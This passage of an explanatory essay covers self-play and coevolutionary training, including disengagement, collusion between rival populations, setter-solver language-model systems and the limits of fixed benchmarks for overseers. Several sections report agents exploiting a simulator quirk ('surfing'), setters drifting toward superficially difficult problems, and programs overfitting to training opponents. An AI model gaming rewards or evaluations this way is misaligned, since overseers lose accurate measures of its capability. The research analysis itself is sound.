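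Later work supports the wide middle. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) raises a reasonable doubt about the original agents, because search programs may not play like people. It cites evidence that the chess program Stockfish imitated human players poorly even with its look-ahead limited to match their strength. The paper therefore used human games from two online platforms, and again found the shape of a spinning top. *JiangJun* (2023) reports the same shape for Xiangqi, or Chinese chess, with the largest levels at middling Elo ratings.

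*JiangJun* also counts three-way cycles directly, as Kumar and colleagues did for their Core War programs, and finds the most among strategies that win 40% to 60% of the time. Arithmetic explains part of this result, because a strategy in a three-way cycle must beat one of the other two and lose to the other. Among 101 strategies, one with 50 wins and 50 losses could belong to at most 2,500 such cycles, compared with 475 for one with 95 wins and 5 losses. Cycles would therefore be somewhat rarer among the strongest strategies in any game, whether or not strong play leaves less room for differences of style.

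The claim that cycles shrink near the top also has weaker support because a sample can reveal only the cycles among the strategies in it. If an odd, generally poor strategy beat the strongest agents, nobody would know until someone found it. Czarnecki and colleagues mention that human players found exploits in OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2, and that the training of AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II system, included "exploiters", agents meant to find weaknesses in the others. They suggest that training algorithms may suffer more from intransitivity than people do. The spinning top is a good reason to expect fewer cycles among strong, conventional players, but an overseer shouldn't take it as evidence that no weak opponent can beat a particular strong agent.

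### Oscillating scores in a recent experiment

Scores in actual training runs often go up and down, which could mean either cycling or escalation. Hill (2025), in *Co-Evolving Complexity*, trained a team of four defenders against an attacker on a grid of ten lanes. The attacker spent energy to create enemy units, choosing their lane, speed, health and other traits, and the defenders tried to survive. Both sides learned at the same time for 500 episodes, and Hill repeated the training 100 times. At the end, the defenders survived an average of 83 steps, compared with 19 when both sides acted at random.

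According to Hill, survival time rose overall but oscillated widely, and the dips often coincided with the attacker finding a new tactic. In one sequence Hill describes, the attacker sends units down both edges of the board, and the defenders learn to spread out. The attacker then switches to placing a tough unit in front of a dangerous one, and the defenders learn to concentrate their fire. Hill calls this both an arms race and a continuous cycle, and argues that it prevents forgetting because the attacker can always return to an abandoned tactic.

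The data do not distinguish between these possibilities. Survival time is a relative score, so its rise alone can't distinguish them. The published curve illustrates the typical pattern rather than recording any one run, and Hill reports no matches between attackers and defenders from different points in training.

One result counts against the simplest kind of cycle, in which the attacker abandons one tactic whenever it adopts the other. In that case, one of the two tactics should be rare at any given moment. But after 500 episodes, the attackers attacked along both edges in 94% of episodes and used the shielding tactic in 98%, so they seem to have kept both. This isn't conclusive, because Hill measured these frequencies only at the end, and an attacker that still uses an old tactic may use it less well than before. To check whether the defenders improved, Hill would need to save defenders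 from before and after each dip and test them against the same attackers. Even those results could be ambiguous, since irregular cycles may leave patterns that are hard to tell from progress.

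## What happens when one side wins too easily?

Two populations that cycle still respond to each other, but once one side wins every match, they disengage and stop responding. Even the simplest numbers game, in which the higher number wins, shows how this happens.

Suppose five attackers have the numbers 61 to 65 and five defenders have the numbers 50 to 54. Every attacker beats every defender, so all the attackers score 100% and all the defenders score 0%. The attacker with 65 is better than the one with 61, but selection uses only scores, and theirs are equal, so it picks parents at random. The defender with 54 is the closest to winning a match, yet it is no more likely to reproduce than the defender with 50.

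From then on, only mutation changes the populations. Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge (2021), in *Substitution of the Fittest*, represent each player as a string of 100 bits, and its number is the count of ones. Each bit mutates with probability $m$ per generation, and a mutated bit becomes a one with probability $\beta$. Without selection, the expected share of ones, $p$, follows

$$p_{t+1} = (1-m)\,p_t + m\beta$$

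so the gap between $p$ and $\beta$ shrinks by a factor of $1-m$ in every generation. At their mutation rate of 0.005, it halves about every 138 generations. When both populations had $\beta = 0.5$, they stayed engaged and reached the maximum of 100 ones. When one had $\beta = 0.75$ and the other $\beta = 0.25$, both climbed to about 50 ones by generation 150. Then the favoured population pulled clear, and the two drifted to about 75 and 25.

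During that drift, the scores stayed at 100% and 0% while the winning side's ability rose by half and the losing side's fell by half. The winners improved only because their mutations happened to favour ones. In most problems, random changes do more harm than good, and *Caring versus Sharing* (Cartlidge and Bullock, 2003) warns that near-optimal populations are likely to degenerate once they disengage.

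Ordinary selection also pushes populations towards this state. Cartlidge considers a contest in which most attackers already beat every defender. Defenders can then be ranked only by their matches against the few attackers that still lose to some of them. But those attackers score lowest, so they leave few offspring, and the next generation has even fewer opponents the defenders could learn from. The risk is greatest when one role is easier than the other, as evading often is at the start of a pursuit game.

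Players can get identical scores even when the populations have not fully separated. If each player meets only five opponents, every defender may happen to draw only attackers it loses to, even though some defenders would beat other attackers in the same population. Cartlidge calls this weaker case contingent disengagement. A developer can check for it by playing more of the possible pairings.

### The same arithmetic in reinforcement learning

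Many developers train language models with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares several attempts at the same task. Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2026), in *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution*, give the formula for the advantage of attempt $i$, which determines how strongly training encourages or discourages it:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

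Here $r_i$ is the attempt's reward, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group. If two of eight attempts succeed and earn 1 while the rest earn 0, then $\mu = 0.25$ and $\sigma \approx 0.43$. Each success has an advantage of about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58, so training makes the successful attempts more likely. If all eight fail, every $r_i - \mu$ is zero and the group teaches the model nothing. The same is true if all eight succeed. (The standard deviation is then zero too, so programs usually add a tiny constant to it to avoid dividing by zero.)

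If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, a group of eight is uniform (all successes or all failures) with probability $p^8 + (1-p)^8$. This probability is less than 1% at $p = 0.5$, 43% at $p = 0.9$, and 92% at $p = 0.99$. A model that wins 99% of the time and an opponent that wins 1% of the time therefore each learn from about one group in thirteen.

A neural network has no random mutations to make it drift when the training signal disappears. However, the GRPO objective that Dineen and colleagues use penalizes the model for moving away from a reference model. If all the answers in every group received the same reward, only this penalty would act, so the model would stop improving and might slowly lose some of what it had learned.

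### Rewarding a moderate winner

Cartlidge and Bullock took a remedy from the biology of disease. When the Australian authorities released the myxoma virus in 1950 to control rabbits, it killed more than 99% of the rabbits it infected. Milder strains later spread, because a virus that kills its host quickly has little time to reach another. Researchers in coevolution often call the population that sets the challenges "parasites" and the one that has to meet them "hosts". Under Cartlidge and Bullock's scheme, called reduced virulence, a parasite earns the most fitness by beating many of the hosts it meets, but fewer than the best parasite does. Cartlidge's thesis gives the formula, which can also be written as a square:

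$$f(x, \lambda) = \frac{2x}{\lambda} - \frac{x^2}{\lambda^2} = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{x}{\lambda}\right)^2$$

A parasite's score $x$ is its number of wins divided by that of the best parasite in its generation, so the best always has $x = 1$. The virulence $\lambda$, between 0.5 and 1, is the score that has the highest fitness. With $\lambda = 0.75$, a moderate winner with $x = 0.75$ has a fitness of $2 - 1 = 1$, while a maximal winner with $x = 1$ has $2.67 - 1.78 = 0.89$.

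| Parasite's score $x$ | Fitness at $\lambda = 1$ | Fitness at $\lambda = 0.75$ | Fitness at $\lambda = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.94 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.89 | 0 |

Cartlidge chose parents through tournaments among five players, in which the fittest always won. Only the order of the fitness values counted, so even a difference of 0.11 could decide a tournament.

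Cartlidge tested the scheme on the numbers game with 25 hosts and 25 parasites. Mutated bits became ones half the time in hosts and 75% of the time in parasites. In a typical run with $\lambda = 1$, the populations disengaged between generations 150 and 175, and again between generations 250 and 500. Cartlidge repeated the run with the same random numbers but lowered $\lambda$ to 0.75 at generation 250, and the second disengagement did not happen. When mutated bits in parasites became ones 90% of the time, the populations disengaged within 50 generations at $\lambda = 1$ and never re-engaged, but at $\lambda = 0.75$ they stayed engaged throughout.

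Lowering $\lambda$ after the populations had separated made no difference, because when all parasites win every match, they all have $x = 1$ and the formula gives them the same fitness, whatever $\lambda$ is. Cartlidge confirmed this by starting 30 runs at each of three virulence levels with the populations already separated. The populations took the same time to re-engage at every level, because re-engagement depended only on chance mutations.

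Reducing virulence keeps the contest going, but it also puts less pressure on players to improve. Cartlidge measured this by having a single population play against itself, which kept it engaged at any virulence. After 600 generations, players had an average of 99.1% ones at $\lambda = 1$, 94.8% at $\lambda = 0.75$ and 75.1% at $\lambda = 0.5$.

Sorting networks are a harder test. Cartlidge evolved networks of 45 comparisons against lists of 13 numbers, with 30 runs per condition, and checked the best networks on every possible input. Both reduced virulence settings did significantly better than full virulence ($\lambda = 1$), especially in small populations. When opponents met at random, full virulence did not do significantly better than using randomly generated lists until the populations reached 100. Random lists are not adapted to the networks' weaknesses, but some will always be hard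 enough to separate good networks from bad ones.

Keeping two sides engaged does not guarantee that they make much progress. When the gap between the populations' average scores widens, Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge's method replaces some of the leading side's best members with copies of its worst, and some of the trailing side's worst members with copies of its best. This kept the populations engaged in all 50 trials for 38 of 50 combinations of mutation bias, compared with 12 combinations for an earlier method that adjusts virulence automatically. Yet each method found a perfect host in every trial for only 18 combinations.

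### Stalls with an even score

Disengagement shows up as a lopsided score, but two populations can also settle at a low level of skill while each wins about half its matches, so the score doesn't reveal the problem. Ficici and Pollack examined this problem in 1998 under the name "mediocre stable states". A common explanation is collusion, in which supposed rivals behave in ways that protect each other's scores. They need not communicate or intend to collude, because selection or training can produce this behavior whenever it is rewarded.

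Cartlidge gives an example with two populations of chess players that take turns to play white. If everyone deliberately loses as black, everyone wins half their games without playing well. This arrangement seems fragile, because a player that tried to win as black would still win all its games as white and might also win some as black. The populations would stay stuck only if learning to win as black took many unrewarded steps.

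Another of Cartlidge's examples is more robust. One population tosses coins and the other predicts the results. Ideally, each predictor would guess heads and tails equally often. But the predictors can instead split into two camps, one that always guesses heads and one that always guesses tails. Against fair coins, every predictor still wins half the time. A coin-tosser gains nothing by favouring heads, because its extra losses to the heads camp equal its extra wins against the tails camp. Yet each predictor is easy to beat, since a player that always tossed tails would defeat every predictor in the heads camp.

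Such camps appeared when Cartlidge simulated a more elaborate coin game. The hosts split under a rule, used by researchers to encourage variety, that divides the credit for beating an opponent among all the hosts that beat it. When Cartlidge combined this rule with $\lambda = 0.5$, the hosts split at first but later became generalists that could handle either result. These were typical single runs, so they show that the camps can form and dissolve, but not how often.

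Cartlidge compares collusion to the informal truces of the First World War, when soldiers in opposing trenches fired at predictable times and avoided firing during each other's meals. The truces ended when officers rotated the troops and ordered raids. A developer could similarly bring in opponents from outside the arrangement, and the coin predictors would immediately lose their even score.

### When one model sets problems for another

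Recent language-model systems often pair a problem-setter with a solver. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), one model plays both roles on coding tasks. In *Survive or Collapse* (2026), the setter writes a program and an input, and a computer runs the program to find the correct output. A filter then determines which problems enter the pool the solver trains on.

If the setter earned a point for every failed attempt, it could win by writing impossible problems, and the solver would learn nothing from them. Ficici and Pollack proposed a remedy in 1998, which they called the "friendly competitor". It rewards a test for being easy for one population of learners and hard for another. Designers of language-model systems usually use a simpler rule and give the setter no reward for problems that the solver always or never solves.

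According to *CompassPlay* (2026), a common choice is to pay $1 - s$ for a partly solved problem, where $s$ is the share of attempts that succeed. This seems to favour problems that the solver almost never solves, but such problems often earn nothing because every attempt fails. If the true success rate is $p$ and the solver makes $k$ attempts, the setter's expected reward is

$$(1-p) - (1-p)^k$$

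With eight attempts, this is highest when the solver succeeds about 26% of the time.

Other rewards aim for one half. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, ask the solver each question ten times and treat its most common answer as correct. If $\hat{p}$ is the share of answers that agree with it, the setter earns

$$r = 1 - 2\left|\hat{p} - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|$$

before a deduction for repetitive questions. The reward is 1 if five of the ten answers agree, 0.6 if seven agree and 0 if all ten agree. Problems near one half are also the ones that most often give GRPO a group with mixed results.

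Reduced virulence leads to almost the same rule. If the best parasite wins every match, the formula with $\lambda = 0.5$ becomes $4x(1-x)$, which also peaks at one half and falls to zero at both ends. But Cartlidge's parasites won or lost real contests, whereas the setter in *R-Zero* is rewarded for disagreement among the solver's answers. Those answers may disagree because a question is hard or because it makes no sense, and they may all agree but be wrong.

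### Did recent runs keep improving?

Learning eventually stalled in most of the recent experiments. Huang and colleagues found that three rounds raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average score on mathematics benchmarks by 6.49 points. With more rounds, performance fell at every model size they tried. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, peaked after one round, and the 4-billion-parameter model peaked after three. The benchmarks did not change, so the solvers must have become worse at those problems, and the Red Queen effect can't explain the declines.

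Dineen and colleagues ran a similar system for five rounds and found that the setter had stopped developing by the second. With 8-billion-parameter models, the average agreement among the solver's answers jumped from 0.71 to 0.92 in a single round, so most new problems were too easy. By the last round, only 6.4% of new problems had agreement in the useful range of 0.3 to 0.7. Simple measures of repeated wording stayed flat throughout and did not detect the problem.

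To keep the setter from settling on a few templates, Dineen and colleagues blocked a different random part of its vocabulary in each batch. With a quarter of the vocabulary blocked, 17.6% of the problems fell in the useful range. After five rounds, the solver averaged 43.8% on the benchmarks, compared with 39.4% for a solver trained with an unrestricted setter and 38.9% for the untrained model. The averages are noisy, with a standard error of 7.7 points on one benchmark in the unrestricted condition. But a separate test supports the result. Dineen and colleagues had another model verify both sets of problems, then trained fresh 4-billion-parameter models on each. The model trained on the more varied set averaged 41.3%, compared with 38.2% for the other.

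The longest run, reported in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026), trained a 7-billion-parameter model to prove 3,323 mathematical statements in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every proof. For each unsolved statement, a setter wrote a simpler related one. The setter's reward depended on the solver's success rate and on a rating from a third model, the guide, which judged whether the new statement was relevant and clearly written.

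Without the guide, the setter drifted toward superficially difficult problems. Eventually, more than 80% of its statements had conclusions made of alternatives joined by "or", compared with less than 10% in the original set. It produced many more problems that the solver could learn from, but they were less helpful for proving the original statements. With the guide, the solver was still improving after 200 rounds, and by then it had proved more of the statements than a 671-billion-parameter model proved in four attempts at each.

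The new system proved almost 10% of the 1,346 statements that ordinary reinforcement learning on the same set had left unproved. The comparison somewhat favors the new system, because it generated about 8 million attempts and the ordinary run about 4 million. The ordinary run also scores zero on these statements by definition, and a second such run would probably have proved a few. Still, Bailey and colleagues report that the new system made steady progress on them from the start, which would be hard to explain by luck alone.

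### Has the learner reached its limit?

In Dineen and colleagues' unrestricted run, the 8-billion-parameter model gained half a point after five rounds. The same model gained nearly five points when its setter wrote more varied problems, so the plateau in the unrestricted run was not the model's limit. An overseer who saw only that run might wrongly conclude that the model had almost nothing left to learn from this kind of training. The mistake matters most if the overseer uses the plateau to estimate how dangerous the model could become, because another developer could train it with a better opponent.

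A stronger opponent is not necessarily a better one. Dineen and colleagues also paired an 8-billion-parameter setter with a 4-billion-parameter solver, and the solver averaged 38.8%, only slightly above the 38.3% it reached with a setter of its own size. Freezing the setter doesn't work well for long either. Bailey and colleagues found that the solver soon mastered the problems a frozen setter could write, and the same happened with the fixed proposer in *Search Self-play*.

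To find out whether a plateau reflects a limit on what the learner can learn, a developer can start by checking how much the rewards vary within each group. If the rewards are the same within nearly every group, the learner is getting almost no information, so the plateau isn't evidence of a limit. Mixed rewards don't rule out a poor opponent, because the setter without a guide supplied many problems of suitable difficulty that taught little of value.

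A more direct test is to copy the stalled learner and train the copies for the same length of time, one against the old opponent and the others against different ones. The developer then gives all the copies the same fixed test. If only the copies with new opponents improve, the old opponent was holding the learner back. If none improves, despite varied opponents and mixed rewards, it becomes more plausible that the learner has reached a limit, but only for that way of training. In Bailey and colleagues' experiments, a different rule for updating the solver made its answers so uniform that success rates clustered at 0 and 1. The setter then earned almost no reward, and the system did no better than that update rule alone.

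Neither Bailey and colleagues nor Dineen and colleagues report running this test on a stalled learner. They changed the setter or the update rule from the beginning, so their results show that a plateau was avoidable, but not that a learner can recover from one. Cartlidge's populations stayed engaged if virulence was low from the start, but lowering it after they had separated had no effect. A solver that now gives the same answer every time may be similarly hard to restart, so a developer should repeat the test with a checkpoint from before the stall.

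## What do escalating agents learn that fixed benchmarks miss?

A fixed benchmark is a set of tasks or opponents that does not change while the agents train. If an agent's score on it rises, weaker opposition can't be the reason, so a fixed benchmark avoids the main problem with relative scores. It has problems of its own, which are easiest to see if we write the score as an average. Suppose the benchmark has $n$ tests, agent $a$ scores $s_i(a)$ on test $i$, and the designer gives that test a weight $w_i$, with the weights adding up to 1. The overall score is

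$$B(a) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, s_i(a)$$

and when training turns agent $a$ into agent $a'$, the score changes by

$$B(a') - B(a) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\bigl[s_i(a') - s_i(a)\bigr]$$

This sum can be zero even if the agent has changed a great deal, because it leaves out any skill that the chosen tests don't exercise. If a predator robot learns to open doors but no test arena has a door, every term stays the same.

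Each term also stops growing as the agent nears the maximum score. Against a benchmark opponent with a fixed Elo rating of 1500, an agent rated 1900 has an expected score of 91%, one rated 2300 has 99.0%, and one rated 2700 has 99.9%. Each agent is rated 400 points above the one before, but the last two would probably both win every game in a 20-game test.

Gains on some tests can also cancel losses on others, as in this invented example:

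| Benchmark opponent | Early agent wins | Late agent wins | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rusher | 90% | 60% | −30 |
| Defender | 70% | 60% | −10 |
| Ambusher | 50% | 60% | +10 |
| Bluffer | 30% | 60% | +30 |
| Average | 60% | 60% | 0 |

The early agent loses most of its games to the bluffer, while the late agent wins most of its games against each of the four opponents. An overseer who saw only the averages would conclude that nothing had changed. Publishing the four results separately would fix this, but the untested door and the opponent that everyone beats would still need new tests.

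Co-training makes all of these problems more likely. Rivals that adapt can push an agent to learn skills its designers never thought to test, to become much stronger than any static opponent, or to favor whatever strategy its current rivals handle badly.

### Six stages of hide-and-seek

In an OpenAI experiment, agents learned things that their designers had not expected. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, trained teams of one to three hiders against one to three seekers in a simulated world with walls, movable boxes and ramps. For the first 40% of each game, the seekers could not move and neither team earned points. After that, the hiders earned 1 point per time step if they were all out of sight and lost 1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers earned the opposite. Agents could grab the boxes and ramps and lock them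 in place, but they earned no direct reward for doing so.

| Games played (approximate) | Side | New strategy |
|---|---|---|
| From the start | Both | Seekers chase and hiders run away |
| 25 million | Hiders | Build a shelter from boxes and lock it |
| 100 million | Seekers | Drag a ramp to the shelter and jump in |
| 110 million | Hiders | Lock the ramps at the edge of the play area first |
| 380 million | Seekers | Use a locked ramp to get on top of a box, then ride the box to the shelter |
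| Later | Hiders | Lock every unused box before building |

The box riding, which Baker and colleagues call "surfing", exploits a quirk of the simulator. An agent can push itself along even when it isn't standing on the ground, so if it stands on a box and grips it, the box moves too. Baker and colleagues had expected ramp locking to be the final stage. If they had written a benchmark then, it would probably have tested shelters and ramps but not surfing. In a variant where hiders had to protect food, the researchers expected them to build a large fort around it, but the hiders pushed the motionless seekers into a corner and walled them in.

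The reward curves were a poor guide to these stages because the reward was a relative score. The hiders' reward even kept falling after they discovered how to stop surfing, probably because teams of one or two often ran out of time to lock all the boxes. Baker and colleagues note that Elo ratings would detect improvement over earlier versions more reliably, but wouldn't distinguish a new strategy from better execution of an old one. They followed the stages by measuring how far boxes and ramps moved and how many the agents locked. This worked because they already knew which objects mattered, and they expected it to become difficult and resource-intensive in larger worlds.

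To measure capability more directly, they gave the agents five new tasks in the same simulated world. For four of the tasks, they reset the network's final layer and continued training. For the fifth, counting boxes, they froze the network and trained only a small classifier on top of it. They compared these networks with ones that had no earlier training and ones previously trained with rewards for reaching rarely visited situations.

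The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better than both comparison groups on three tasks: locking a box and returning to the starting point, working out the order in which to lock four boxes, and placing boxes on marked sites. They did slightly worse than the agents trained to explore at counting boxes that had disappeared behind a wall. At building a shelter around a cylinder, they reached the same final reward as the untrained networks but learned a little more slowly, which is odd because hiders had built shelters for hundreds of millions of games. Baker and colleagues suggest that the skills were too entangled with the rest of the network to reuse. Resetting the final layer may also have disconnected those skills from the network's actions, so the test measures how easily a skill carries over to a new task and may miss a skill that the original agent had.

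Agents saved from different stages also had mixed results. On the lock-and-return task, results improved with every stage, and last-stage agents did 20% better than first-stage agents. First-stage agents were excellent at counting, but later agents lost the ability. On the two building tasks, the stage made little difference, even though first-stage agents had never used tools. An average over the five tasks would have combined the gain in memory with the loss in counting.

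Researchers have since become more careful about inferring general ability from such a sequence. In *MatrixWorld*, Sun, Chang and colleagues (2023) stress that agents can keep adapting to each other without becoming stronger or more general, and that the environment limits what they can learn. For example, agents can't learn to use tools in a chase that has none. The hide-and-seek results fit this view. Only two stages appeared with one agent per side, no walls and fixed starting positions, and Baker and colleagues doubted that even the full version would produce a seventh stage.

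### Can games teach a language model mathematics?

Language models allow a more direct test of transfer than the hide-and-seek agents did, because they can attempt a mathematics problem straight after playing a game. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained models on noughts and crosses, Kuhn poker (a tiny version of poker) and a simple negotiation game. A single model played both sides, reasoning in text before each move. Each side received 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The training included no mathematics problems.

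Moving first is an advantage in some of these games, so the method subtracts each role's average reward from the reward for each game. If the first player earns 0.4 on average, a win as first player counts as 0.6 and a loss as −1.4. Without this adjustment, the model gradually stopped writing out its reasoning, and its mathematics score fell from 35% to 12%.

Liu and colleagues tested the models on six mathematics benchmarks and two of general knowledge and reasoning. As a control, they trained the same models to imitate 25,000 winning games played by a larger model. The table gives the average scores in per cent:

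| Starting model | Before training | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

Self-play did best in every row. Training on Kuhn poker alone brought the smallest model to 43.4%. But imitation produced more than half of that model's gain, so much of the benefit came from the games themselves and not from an adapting opponent. The two models already trained to follow instructions or to reason gained only 2.0 and 1.4 points. The first three models' larger gains may therefore come partly from learning to give organised answers, which the other two could already do. The 4-billion-parameter base model had plenty of room to improve in this way, because it initially did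 worse at noughts and crosses than a player choosing moves at random.

Liu and colleagues also trained models against opponents that never changed. Training collapsed against random opponents, and fixed language models helped only at first. The comparison doesn't quite isolate the effect of adaptation, because the model facing Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite had won none of its games by step 16 and can't have learned much from them. An opponent closer to its level might have helped more.

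To explain the transfer, Liu and colleagues used another language model to classify the reasoning in 290 games and 46,792 mathematics solutions. Late in training, the model worked through separate cases in 72% of games and 71% of solutions. It calculated expected values in 78% of games but only 28% of solutions. These habits spread as the mathematics scores rose, which makes it plausible that they caused the rise but doesn't establish it.

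### Later replications and challenges

Two other groups have since compared their own methods with SPIRAL, and both found smaller gains from it. *MARSHAL* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that SPIRAL raised the average score of Qwen3-4B, a model that can already reason, from 60.7% to 63.8% across seven benchmarks. Nearly all of the increase came from two of them. The score on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, did not change, and the score on graduate-level science questions fell by 2 points.

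In *Stratagem*, Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026) ran SPIRAL's published code on the same 4-billion-parameter base model that Liu and colleagues had used. The average gain over the same eight benchmarks was about 4.4 points, compared with 10.5 for Liu and colleagues, and half of the smaller gain came from a single benchmark. The score on one 40-problem competition test fell from 50% to 45%, a difference of only two answers. The runs may also have differed in length. Feng and colleagues report about 30 GPU-hours of training in their set-up, whereas Liu and colleagues used eight faster GPUs for about 25 hours, or about 200 GPU-hours.

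Feng and colleagues also object to the method itself, because a model gets the same reward for winning whether it used a general approach, such as listing the cases and computing the expected value of each, or a trick that works only in the game, such as remembering that a king beats a queen. They had GPT-4 rate how abstract the reasoning in each game was, and reduced the reward signal for games with low ratings. Their model averaged 43.3%, compared with 37.5% for their run of SPIRAL. That gain supports the objection, but 43.3% is also close to the 44.5% that Liu and colleagues reported without such ratings.

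Transfer from games does not seem to require co-trained opponents. In *GlyphBench*, Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 100 games, including puzzles and arcade games. It then scored 63.5% on a separate set of reasoning problems, ahead of versions trained on mathematics or code. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) reports that training a model from a different family on puzzles alone improved the best results it could reach on hard mathematics over repeated attempts. The reinforcement learning stage also made that model less likely to abandon a failing approach, a loss that an average score could easily hide.

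Together, these results make it likely that games can improve a model's reasoning on other tasks. The size of the effect is uncertain, as is how much of it depends on an opponent that adapts.

### Why the game score can't reveal these gains

In *SPIRAL*, the model's win rate against its own version from 16 steps earlier was 52.3% at step 16, 51.7% at step 128 and 50.9% at step 384. It stayed close to 50% even as the benchmark average rose by ten points. Small advantages can add up. If the model won 51.6% of games after every 16 steps, it would gain about 11 Elo points each time. Over 24 intervals, that comes to about 270 points, or an expected score of 82% against the starting model, provided the results are transitive. A developer would need roughly 4,000 games to distinguish 51.6% from 50% with reasonable confidence.

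A fixed opponent makes the improvement at games easy to see. Against Gemini-2.0-Flash, the 4-billion-parameter model's average score over six games rose from 18.7% to 59.5%. But this score doesn't measure mathematical ability, because it depends only on how the model responds to positions in those games. Two models could make the same move in every position and still give different answers to every mathematics question. The training program also extracts only the move and ignores the text before it, so a good argument and a lucky guess earn the same reward if they lead to the same move.

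Choosing between models by their scores on the training game can also favour the one that generalises worse. Yuan and colleagues trained one model on noughts and crosses by self-play and another against a fixed expert. Moving first, the expert-trained model scored 88 on noughts and crosses and the self-play model 75. On Connect Four, a harder game that neither had practised, the expert-trained model scored 20 and the self-play model 31. However, *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, warns that self-play can also create "brittle competence".

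Even a test outside the game measures a model only under the conditions of that test. Yuan and colleagues' most broadly trained model scored 4.5 points below the original model when each answered science questions on its own. When several copies of each model debated questions from the same benchmark, the trained model scored 7.6 points above the original. An auditor who tested the trained model only on its own would have missed this gain.

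### Fixed and changing opponents in capture-the-flag

If fixed tests go stale, one remedy is to change the tests along with the agents. Li, Ge and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Beyond Static Evaluation*, using a capture-the-flag game between two teams of three vehicles on a 160-by-80-metre field. Their system, FAMOU, starts with four handwritten strategies in Python. A language model repeatedly rewrites these programs, and the system selects among them by a weighted average of their results against a pool of opponents. This average has the same form as the benchmark score $B(a)$ above, except that the opponents and weights change during the run.

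Whenever the system finds a new champion, it adds that champion to the pool and doubles the weight of the opponent that the champion handles worst. If five opponents each have a weight of 0.2, the hardest rises to 0.4 and the others drop to 0.15. The system plays 20 games per opponent before it accepts a champion, because scores from three games per opponent barely correlated (0.11) with scores from longer tests.

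Li and colleagues compared FAMOU with two similar systems, ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve, which kept their opponents fixed. Each system had 400 rounds of rewriting and three separate runs. The final test used ten opponents, five from the training pool and five that no system had trained against. With the better of two language models, the average win rates were:

| System | Five training opponents | Five held-out opponents | All ten |
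|---|---|---|---|
| FAMOU | 74.3% | 61.7% | 68.0% |
| ShinkaEvolve | 78.0% | 34.2% | 56.1% |
| OpenEvolve | 68.8% | 31.2% | 50.0% |

ShinkaEvolve does best against the five training opponents. It does much worse against the others, which suggests that its programs had adapted to the training opponents' quirks. The ten-opponent average is also misleading, because OpenEvolve's programs beat ShinkaEvolve's in direct matches despite their lower average.

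It is less clear that the changing opponents caused FAMOU's advantage. FAMOU used more computing per round, and Li and colleagues tested each of its parts separately in only one run. Without new champions in the pool, a combined score for wins and margins fell from 0.521 to 0.450, a difference that chance could explain (p = 0.084). Without the 20-game checks, it fell to 0.385, so more careful measurement may have mattered more than changing the opponents. Outside these tests, FAMOU placed first on real vehicles and third in simulation at a 2026 competition.

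The win rate does not show how the programs improved. Li and colleagues read the code and found tactics that none of the starting programs contained. One program simulated the next second and a half for each of 23 possible headings before choosing where to steer.

### Where fixed benchmarks help

The capture-the-flag study used a fixed benchmark to argue for training against changing opponents. FAMOU's training scores in rounds 50 and 350 were not comparable because they came from different pools of opponents. To check whether the programs were improving, Li and colleagues tested them against the same ten opponents every 40 rounds. For the same reason, the Core War experiment used human-written programs as a benchmark, and *R-Zero* used fixed mathematics problems.

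Fixed tests also require fewer pairings. Testing 100 checkpoints against ten opponents takes 1,000 pairings, while playing 100 predators against 100 prey takes 10,000. Fixed tests can still be slow, since each full test in the capture-the-flag study took about ten hours. Because the test opponents come from outside the run, the agents can't settle into easy play with them or cycle through strategies together. This holds only if developers keep the tests out of training and selection. ShinkaEvolve's five training opponents were also fixed, and high scores against them meant little.

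A clear rise on held-out tests is good evidence that agents are still learning, while a flat score leaves the question open. Fixed tests are much less useful for finding out what the agents are learning. They can track a skill that someone has already identified, such as remembering a starting point, but Baker and colleagues discovered surfing by watching the agents play.

Fixed benchmarks are most useful for judging what agents can do outside training, because they can include tasks that never occur there. A high score shows that an agent has a capability under the test's conditions. A low score is weaker evidence that it lacks the capability, since it might succeed with more practice or in a different arrangement, as Yuan and colleagues' model did in debate. An auditor can reduce what the benchmark misses by adding a test whenever someone notices a new strategy and running it on saved checkpoints.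 Reporting the new tests separately keeps the original score comparable over time.

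## What can matches against past opponents reveal?

Saved checkpoints can also play each other. Someone has to write a fixed benchmark, but a training run supplies past opponents as a by-product, and they become stronger as the agents do. The results go into a cross-play matrix, a table with one side's checkpoints as rows and the other side's as columns. Building one takes four steps:

1. Save a copy of both sides at intervals during training.
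2. Play every saved agent from one side against every saved agent from the other. If results vary by chance, repeat each pairing. With 100 games, a score near 50% has a standard error of 5 points.
3. Enter the scores in the table, oldest checkpoints first.
4. Compare scores only along a row or down a column.

The last step matters most because, as Bader-Natal and Pollack point out, two entries are comparable only if one player stays the same. The opponent is fixed within a column, so a score that rises down the column means that the row players are getting better against that opponent. Both players change along the diagonal, which is also the problem with a training curve.

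### Three runs with the same training score

The three matrices below are invented. Each cell shows side A's score as a percentage, and the bold diagonal shows matches between contemporaries. Every diagonal score is 50% in all three matrices, so the training logs would look identical.

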